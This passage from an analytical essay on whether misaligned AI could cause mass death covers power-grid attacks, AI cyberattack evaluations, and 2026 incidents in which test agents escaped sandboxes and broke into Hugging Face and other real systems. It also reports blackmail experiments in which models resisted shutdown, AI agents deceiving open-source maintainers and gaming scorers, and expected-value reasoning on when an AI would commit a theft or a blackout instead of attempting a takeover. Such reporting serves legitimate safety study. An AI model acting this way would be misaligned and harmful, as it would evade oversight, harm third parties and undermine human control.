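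The European Central Bank nevertheless wanted banks to tell customers to keep enough cash in case their bank stopped working. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, had already suggested keeping a few weeks' spending money in cash. That would help a household through a bank outage of a few weeks if shops still had goods to sell.

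## What an attack on the power grid could do, and to whom

People can ration goods and use cash while their banks are down. A power cut is harder to work around, because it stops water pumps, fridges, most heating and, once the backup fuel runs out, hospitals. Hackers have caused blackouts, but the largest ones on record had other causes. An AI also depends on electricity, so attacking a grid could harm the AI itself.

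### How a grid stays up

Grids store very little of the electricity that people use, so power stations have to supply as much as customers draw, second by second. Operators watch the balance through the grid's frequency. Generators across mainland Europe turn in step to produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz). If customers draw more than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The energy in their spinning parts covers the gap for a few seconds. If nothing else responds, the frequency at first falls each second by

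f × L / 2H

Here f is the normal frequency, L is the share of supply just lost, and H is how many seconds the spinning parts could power the whole grid by themselves. If H is 4 seconds and a fault removes 5% of supply, the frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz a second and reaches 49 hertz in just over three seconds. Batteries and reserve power stations normally act before then. If they don't, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 hertz to save the rest of the grid.

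Other automatic devices, called protection relays, disconnect a line, transformer or generator when its current, voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. This protects expensive machinery, but the equipment still connected then has to carry the extra load. Suppose three lines carry 80 megawatts each into a city, and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them too and the city loses power. This is a cascading failure, in which each failed part overloads or disconnects the next. In August 2003, a cascading failure that began in Ohio with overgrown trees and a software fault cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

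Operators try to prevent cascades by leaving enough spare capacity for the grid to withstand the loss of any single large component. In the example, they would allow only 66 megawatts on each line. This works well against storms and worn-out parts, which usually cause one failure at a time, but less well against an intelligent attacker, who could try to cause several at once.

Restarting the grid takes hours because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Operators begin with the few that can start without it, often hydroelectric dams, and use them to start others. They then reconnect customers in small groups, because adding too many at once would pull the frequency down and cause another collapse.

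If an attack destroyed large equipment, some areas could wait much longer for power to return. The biggest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a power transformer at about 128 weeks in 2025. Utilities keep some spares and can often reroute power, so losing a few transformers wouldn't black out a whole country for that long, but losing dozens in the same region could mean months of rationing.

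### What hackers have managed, and what cold weather has

On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of systems at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand, restoring everyone's electricity within about six hours. A year later a second attack, on a substation near Kyiv, cut about a fifth of the city's power for roughly an hour, until staff restored it by hand. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers in Kyiv had probably hoped to damage equipment and failed. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

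The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 had more targets but caused less disruption. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attacks came during snowstorms and freezing weather, and CERT Polska compares them to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and security software stopped the attack on the heating plant. CERT Polska says the national grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

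The public didn't hear about one other target until August. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a smaller plant, supplying heat to 50,000 people, where the attackers did shut down a steam turbine. Operators reacted quickly and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska attributes the December attacks to a group that others link to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firms ESET and Dragos blame a different group, with moderate confidence.

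A similar incident in Britain in July 2026 put a small generator out of action for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". In the United States, no cyberattack has blacked out the grid, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*.

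Texas suffered far more in February 2021 without any attack. A winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment while people turned up their heating. The grid operator cut off customers to match demand to the remaining supply, and later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a complete collapse that could have lasted weeks. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from the cold. The count includes deaths that would have happened even without the power cuts.

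The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 spread much faster. Voltage rose across southern Spain, and generators disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage higher still. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The Spanish government's investigation found no sign of a cyberattack.

| Event | Cause | Who lost power | For how long | Deaths | Estimated losses |
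|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | None reported | No figure |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Hackers | Part of Kyiv | About an hour | None reported | No figure |
| Texas, February 2021 | Winter storm | More than 4.5 million homes and businesses | Up to four days | 246, from the whole storm | $80–130 billion, including storm damage |
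| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Runaway voltage | More than 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | At least seven in Spain, according to news reports | €1.6 billion in Spain, according to employers |
| Poland, December 2025 | Hackers | Nobody | – | None reported | No figure |

Hackers might be able to do much more damage than the attacks in the table did, since those reflect only what particular groups managed on particular days, and the accidents show how badly a modern grid can fail. Still, Russell's Chernobyl-scale attack would kill about 4,000 people, 16 times the official toll in Texas. A blackout would probably have to last for weeks, or come in very cold or hot weather, to kill that many.

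### Fifty generators and 93 million people

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario for a much more destructive attack. In it, hackers spend months preparing and plant malicious software undetected in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. On the chosen day the software damages 50 generators, and cascading failures cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Some get power back within a day, while others wait for weeks. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail, and stopped pumps disrupt water supplies.

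Lloyd's estimated the cost to the American economy at $243 billion over five years, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario. It called the scenario improbable but technically possible, and thought insurers should be able to survive it.

For such an attack to succeed, the attackers must stay hidden for months, their software must work on machines they have never been able to test it on, and it must work at dozens of sites before staff at the others can react. The attack on Poland's heating plant failed after months of preparation. But remote commands can cause physical damage. In a 2007 test, American government engineers used them to wreck a large diesel generator.

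The cost estimate, about $2,600 for each person cut off, looks reasonable beside the real blackouts. Texas lost between $2,800 and $4,500 for each of its 29 million people, although that includes burst pipes and other storm damage. Spain lost only about €33 a head, because the power was back the next morning. Most of the harm comes from how long a blackout lasts, so an attacker who wanted to do serious damage would have to stop people from repairing the grid as well as switch it off.

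### How well AI systems do against simulated plants

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs physical equipment such as substations, pumps and power plants. Breaking into one is often easier than knowing how to do damage with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security firm Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most never reached any machinery. In those that did, the damage depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment, which usually takes years of working in an industry. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a vendor's count of only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

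An AI system trained on many engineering manuals might supply some of that knowledge. AISI, which built the simulated company network, tests this with a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model failed to complete the simulated attack in April 2026. It got stuck in the office computers, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

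Like the company network, Cooling Tower was small and undefended, and AISI gave the model its initial access. The consultancy Booz Allen used a more realistic target, an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of real devices, firewalls and security software. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models reached all eight goals, which included taking control of a robotic arm. One model got from the edge of the network to the part that controls machinery in just over 16 minutes. The defences slowed the models or raised alerts, but the models often found another route. A person had to approve any physical action before it happened.

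In a third test, the security firm Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and asked them to plan attacks, but not to carry them out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. The best model that anyone can download did so in 36%. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in alarming results, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

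The AISI results also predate the strongest model now in use, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), that rating means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. The testing company Irregular agreed that the model could be a real danger, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

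None of these tests involved a national grid, where an attacker would have to damage many sites before operators could respond. Tests on robotic arms and simulated cooling equipment are decent evidence that AI could help disable one plant, but weaker evidence that it could produce the Lloyd's scenario. The added difficulty is partly one of scale, though, and software can work on many sites at once, which a small team of human specialists can't do.

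### Real attacks with AI in them

In the clearest public case, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the results. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified a system linked to the water controls as an important target without prompting. The attacker tried to get into the controls but failed. Dragos, which investigated, found that the AI had sped up known methods and invented no new ones.

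That case is worrying mainly because the attacker seems to have had no earlier interest in industrial equipment. The attacker broke in for customer records and only then thought of targeting the water supply. But a person was still directing the attack.

In August, five American agencies warned that AI was being used against a widely installed family of Siemens industrial controllers, a type of equipment used by energy and water companies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). Unidentified hackers were using AI-written programs to look for vulnerable equipment and prepare attacks, according to Greig (*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). Siemens replied that the warning described no new flaws in its products (Smart Industry, *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens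 PLCs*).

It is unknown whether AI played a part in other attacks. Hackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states during 2026 and caused some flooding, but Help Net Security says nobody has publicly attributed those incidents, or the British power plant shutdown, to AI.

The same goes for the attack on French supermarkets in October 2026. Somebody interfered with the refrigeration controls at about 700 stores, and The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that no group has claimed responsibility. Some fridges and freezers stayed at up to 50°C for around six hours, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C*, and the head of one chain said the attack could cost tens of millions of euros. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown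 after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors are also investigating fires that broke out.

Landymore says nobody has confirmed that AI was involved, but thinks it likely because so many programmers now use AI. That reasoning would apply to almost any attack in 2026. The incident better illustrates how equipment from a single supplier can let an attacker do physical damage at hundreds of sites overnight, with or without AI.

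### The attacker's own electricity bill

Criminals rarely want to wreck power stations, because they want money and deaths hurt their profits. States hold back partly because other states could retaliate. A misaligned AI might not care about money or retaliation, but it has its own reason to hold back, because its data centres need a great deal of power.

When the grid fails, batteries keep a typical data centre going for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for at least 12 hours, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. After that they need deliveries. A data centre that draws one gigawatt would burn about 6.5 million litres of diesel a day, or roughly 200 tanker loads. The tankers would have to fill up at depots that may have no power either, and hospitals and water companies would want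 the same fuel.

Some AI companies generate their own electricity from gas, which helps only while the gas keeps coming. In Texas, the power cuts shut down some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations. Solar panels and large batteries would keep working longer, but running an AI data centre on them would take a lot of land. Backup power at a data centre also wouldn't supply the factories that make its replacement chips and cooling pumps.

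A national blackout lasting weeks would therefore be a strange choice for an AI whose computers were mostly in that country. It could still gain from a more limited attack, or from the threat of one:

- An AI could threaten a blackout to stop people from switching it off. The threat is worth most while the lights are on, as with a threat to freeze payments. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to parts of the country's infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to have the option of disrupting it in a crisis. An AI could keep the same sort of access in reserve.
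- A few hours of darkness could keep governments and security teams busy while the AI did something else, such as copying itself to computers elsewhere. Backup power would easily cover that long.
- A regional blackout could hurt a rival more than the attacker. Suppose an AI has 40 units of computing power and a rival has 60, but only 5% of the first AI's computers are in the affected region, compared with 60% of the rival's. The attack leaves them with 38 and 24 units, so the first AI's share rises from 40% to 61%.

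Each of these has a serious drawback. People might respond to a threat by disconnecting data centres at once. A blackout big enough to distract a government would also start the largest investigation the electricity industry has ever had. The attack on a rival works only if the rival's backup power fails or runs out of fuel before the outage ends.

An AI that meant to take over would usually get more from controlling a grid than from breaking it. Cutting the power is one of the few ways people could shut down a data centre they no longer controlled. An AI that ran the grid could keep its own supply on, and deciding who else had power would give it a strong means of making people cooperate. Destroying the grid would give it neither advantage. A long blackout is therefore more likely to come from a human enemy, a weaker AI with a short-term goal, or a struggle that got out of hand than from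 a superintelligence carrying out a careful plan.

### Why a long blackout would leave survivors

Puerto Rico is the best guide to what a long blackout does to people. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of its grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. A study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about 0.09% of a population of 3.3 million. At the same rate, a worldwide blackout would kill about seven million people.

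The real number would surely be much higher. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from places that still had electricity, and many residents left. With the power off everywhere, nobody could send help, and cities would soon run short of clean water and food. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on threats to the grid, told Congress in 2015 that a collapse lasting a year could kill up to 90% of Americans. No detailed model supports that figure, and many experts consider it far too high. Even at 90%, about 34 million Americans would survive.

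People elsewhere would have a better chance. The world has many separate grids, so a cascade in North America can't spread to Europe or Asia, and an attacker would have to bring down each one separately. About 700 million people already live without any electricity. They wouldn't have to learn to do without it, though many would suffer if imported food, fertiliser and medicine stopped arriving.

Repair also limits the harm. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones since 2022. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2024 that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war generating capacity. Ukrainians have endured long and deadly blackouts, but engineers keep restoring supply while the attacks continue. A hacker who can't also destroy replacement equipment would find it harder than Russia has to keep the power off.

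To kill everyone by cutting off electricity, an AI would have to keep every grid down for years, stop people from building small ones, and then find another way to kill anyone who could live without electricity. Throughout, it would also need its own power supply and machines to maintain it. An AI able to do all that would already have taken over, and it would have quicker ways to kill people.

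## What misaligned AI systems have done so far

No public report describes an AI system that tried to seize power or set out to kill people. But in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Researchers have also put AI models into invented situations where harming someone would help the model. These incidents and experiments are the only direct evidence of how misaligned systems behave. Their implications for a superintelligence depend on what each system was trying to achieve, and whether it intended the harm or caused it while pursuing another goal.

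### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see what the models could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

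OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. One was Ryan Greenblatt, who also made the estimate of deaths after a takeover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a place to leave messages for each other, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

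The trouble began with unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. They decided to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find the answer in private files at Hugging Face.

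OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Any agent could have submitted its flag on the first night and received full marks, so the attack gained the agents nothing, even by their own standards.

METR had an AI system label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| What the agent wanted | Agents out of 100 |
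|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To see what it could find | 44 |
| To do a job that another agent had given it | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The list of motives doesn't include hurting Hugging Face or its users. METR didn't have time to check the sorting closely, so the smaller figures are rough, but OpenAI also found in its own investigation that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test.

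The harm was real but limited. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login details and some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR describes one agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen login details.

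### What the agents knew

METR found strong evidence that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and found no case where an agent decided that it was allowed. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

A few agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first dropped it. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Three to six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did.

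The agents' behavior is relevant to the hope that an AI would spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly. Many of these agents had something like a scruple, and most of those overrode it to do better on a test. This is limited evidence of whether an AI would kill, since plenty of people who would trespass would never kill. METR could have learned more by studying whether the agents would do something much worse in other circumstances, but it had agreed with OpenAI not to.

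The agents' interest in computers and login details fits instrumental convergence well. OpenAI says some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever access and information might be useful to the group. Agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, and one went ahead after another agent asked whether it accepted "permadeath". This fits less neatly, but the theory allows for it, because an agent that values survival only as a means would give it up when that served its goal better. The agents' behaviour suggests that threatening individual agents with shutdown may do little to deter a group that shares a goal.

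METR's evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model lied about what it found. The agents had also put false entries in about 7% of their records. The false entries METR found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

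OpenAI thinks its own training contributed to the breach. It reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that the training had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common as the run went on. In later tests comparing different conditions, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The breach is therefore a poor guide to how often the public version of a model would do the same, though it is better evidence of what the underlying model learned in training.

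### Other break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

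| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get further into a security company | Suspected the truth early on, then talked itself out of it |
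| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the target was real, and stopped |

All three models were trying to find a hidden flag. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it tried several ways to get money to pay for one. When those failed, it found a free email service instead. This is a small example of an AI seeking money only as a means to another goal.

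Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, which acted on false information and stopped when it worked out the truth. That view is generous to Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

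AISI found the most manipulative behaviour of the summer in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, all of which had permission to use the internet. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are unreliable because the runs influenced each other. One agent took most of the actions in a long campaign, and later agents found and used things it had left online.

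That agent wanted to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project and posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and concluded that the agent had deceived people to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or not to, though OpenAI says its instructions listed which systems were in and out of bounds. AISI still isn't sure when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

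AISI then tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation where no real person could be affected. On 28 September it reported that Astra went outside its task to attack software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in independent tests Astra created fake identities, and that it sometimes asked for permission and then carried on without a human's approval.

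According to Socket, OpenAI's launch announcement left out these findings and portrayed Astra as far better behaved than Sol. Both accounts could be right if most of OpenAI's tests gave a model little reason to break rules. Astra could then behave better on average but worse in tasks where it could do real damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

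Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve that problem. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

### Blackmail and a cancelled rescue

In the 2026 incidents, agents had little or nothing to gain from hurting anyone. Anthropic had already designed an experiment in which harming someone could benefit the agent. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, a model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon.

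Many of the models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In these runs, the models had both a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction and a reason to avoid replacement. Either one was enough to make some models blackmail him, but with neither they hardly ever did.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert would call for help unless the model cancelled it, so he would die only if the model acted. More than half of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. In their written reasoning, they often treated his death as a way to prevent the shutdown, so this is the closest the evidence comes to an AI choosing to kill a person as a means to an end.

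Nobody was in danger, and the models may have known it. When researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was a test. This is evidence that the model wasn't just playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs isn't always reliable.

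A better criticism is that the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options and put the affair and the shutdown next to each other in a short pile of emails. They admitted that this might have suggested to the model that it was expected to use the affair. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would blackmail a real employer, and the researchers knew of no real case.

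Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raised a broader objection to research on scheming AI. They compared this research with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for studies to use proper control conditions and describe AI in less human terms. Lynch and colleagues did run some controls, so the objection applies less to their study than to many others.

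Newer models do far better on the same test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the signs of such recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, some misbehaviour returned. Training also removed the blackmail without removing the readiness to break rules for a result. Opus 4.7, which is also newer than Haiku 4.5, kept attacking a company that it had identified as real.

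### Models that turn hostile

A separate group of experiments has produced models that express ill will towards people for no apparent purpose, unlike the blackmail in the email experiment, which served one.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

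In a control condition, where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code had no such effect. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users, rather than about code. OpenAI's researchers later found patterns inside such models that resemble a villainous character, and showed that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. Other teams produced the same effect by training models, even very small ones, on bad medical advice and risky financial tips.

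A model's statement that humans should be slaves is weak evidence that it would try to enslave them. The eight questions were ones that tended to bring out the behaviour, and a model that has learned to talk like a villain may have no plan behind what it says. Even so, the experiments weaken the argument that an AI could be hostile to humans only if it had evolved to be or someone had designed it that way, because here the hostility was an accident of training.

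MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested a model under conditions closer to those behind the Hugging Face breach. They gave the model documents that described ways of cheating on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways it had not been trained to. When they asked it to help with a project for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

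OpenAI's research model had also learned to cheat in training. If cheating reliably made models hostile, some of the 700 agents might have shown hostility, since they had access to another company's systems for two days and wrote out their reasoning at length. METR's list of their motives doesn't include it. The agents tended to be loyal to each other and careless of everyone else, which is different from malice, though the harm to a victim might be the same.

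### From these systems to a superintelligence

These cases support some steps of the argument for extinction much more than others. They are good evidence that training can produce systems that knowingly break rules to reach a goal, gather access and money along the way, and deceive people who get in their way. Critics can no longer call this pure speculation, as some did a few years ago. But the goals were small. An agent trying to get a passing score on a test has no use for the Earth's surface, and it would have had no further use for Hugging Face once it had the score.

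The fact that nobody died at Hugging Face is also little reassurance. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model would kill people if killing served its goal. Everyone there would be certain to survive a model that would never kill, but would also have, say, a 95% chance of surviving one that would kill for its goal, because deaths there wouldn't have helped it find out about a scorer. Seeing that nobody died should then lower the estimate only from 50% to about 49%. The cancelled rescue is more informative on this point because the death did serve the model's goal, though only in a story that the researchers had written.

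The known cases are also a biased sample, because they come from systems that were too weak or too careless to stay hidden, and a superintelligence would be neither. The Hugging Face agents set off alarms and left a record of tens of thousands of messages, yet OpenAI took until 20 July to connect the agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July. A system that could foresee an investigation would have reason to leave no such trail.

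These cases are most relevant to the ways an AI could cause mass death without hating people. An AI whose factories overheated the planet would be disregarding other people's interests while it pursued its task, as these agents did on a much smaller scale. Whether it would stop when it noticed people dying depends on its scruples, and the agents' record on that is mixed. One model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but hundreds of others knew that they were out of bounds and continued because the task was impossible and everyone else was doing it.

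## When an AI would choose a smaller harm over a takeover attempt

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no long-term plans that the break-in could ruin. A misaligned AI that hoped to take over one day would have such plans to consider. It could try to take over at once, behave well and wait, or do some limited harm now, such as robbing a bank. Its choice would depend heavily on how likely a takeover was to succeed, so a weak system could steal while a strong one with the same goals behaved perfectly.

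### A thief with something to lose

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that a takeover is worth V = 1,000 to an AI and would succeed with probability p. The AI could also steal money worth 2 to it, with a 3% chance that somebody discovers the theft and ends its plans. Waiting for a chance to take over is worth pV. Stealing first and then waiting is worth

2 + 0.97pV

The theft brings in 2 but puts 3% of the AI's prospects at risk, so it is worthwhile only while the chance of a successful takeover is below about 6.7%. The money might also make a takeover more likely, for example if the AI used it to buy more computers. The last column of the table shows the case where the money raises p by two percentage points.

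| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Waiting | Theft that only brings in money | Theft that also raises the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 50.5 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 500 | 487 | 506.4 |
| 98% | 980 | 952.6 | 972 |

If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success, the stolen money has to raise that chance by about 1.3 percentage points to justify the risk of the theft. If the chance is already above 97.2%, no theft can justify the risk, even one that would make success certain.

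The table assumes that nothing else threatens the AI while it waits, but companies often replace their models. Suppose the AI has only a 10% chance of surviving with its goals intact until a takeover attempt would have a 50% chance of success. Waiting is then worth 50 instead of 500, and theft becomes worthwhile again. An immediate takeover attempt with a 5% chance of success would also be no worse than waiting.

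### Substitute, step or mistake

For an AI with little hope of taking over, a bank raid is an alternative to trying. It wants the money for what it can buy, and it has only a small chance of takeover to lose if it is caught. Such an AI is fairly easy to deter. If the chance of discovery rises from 3% to 5%, the AI in the table's top row does better not to steal for the money alone. Thompson's AI similarly obeys the law while a government can still punish it.

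A stronger AI would cause a smaller harm mainly as a step towards takeover. The harm would have to raise its chance of success by more than the risk of discovery lowered it, which rules out most spectacular attacks. If a blackout carried a 50% risk of exposing the AI, the blackout would have to double the AI's chance of takeover to be worth causing. If the risk were only 0.1%, an AI that already had a 50% chance of takeover would need to gain only about 0.05 percentage points.

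Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* includes a story, set in March 2028, about a misaligned model called CoCo-Q. The model finds security holes in its data centre but decides that exploiting them isn't worth the risk of exposure. It never tries to take over, but it quietly sabotages research that might reveal its goals, especially work that people find hard to check. A capable AI's small harms would probably look more like this sabotage than like a robbery. They also needn't be part of a larger plan from the start. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith notes that an AI might at first want only a little more freedom, a few more resources or better odds of survival.

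An AI might also choose a smaller harm because it misjudges the chance of discovery or how much it stands to gain. That mistake could expose the AI and ruin better plans. The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing and set off alarms, so it would have been a terrible move for a system secretly preparing a takeover.

Investigators couldn't tell from the size of a harm whether the AI chose it instead of a takeover attempt or as a step toward one. They could learn more from what the AI did with any money it stole, since buying computers and hiding copies of itself on them would suggest the second.

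### What Carlsmith adds to the choice

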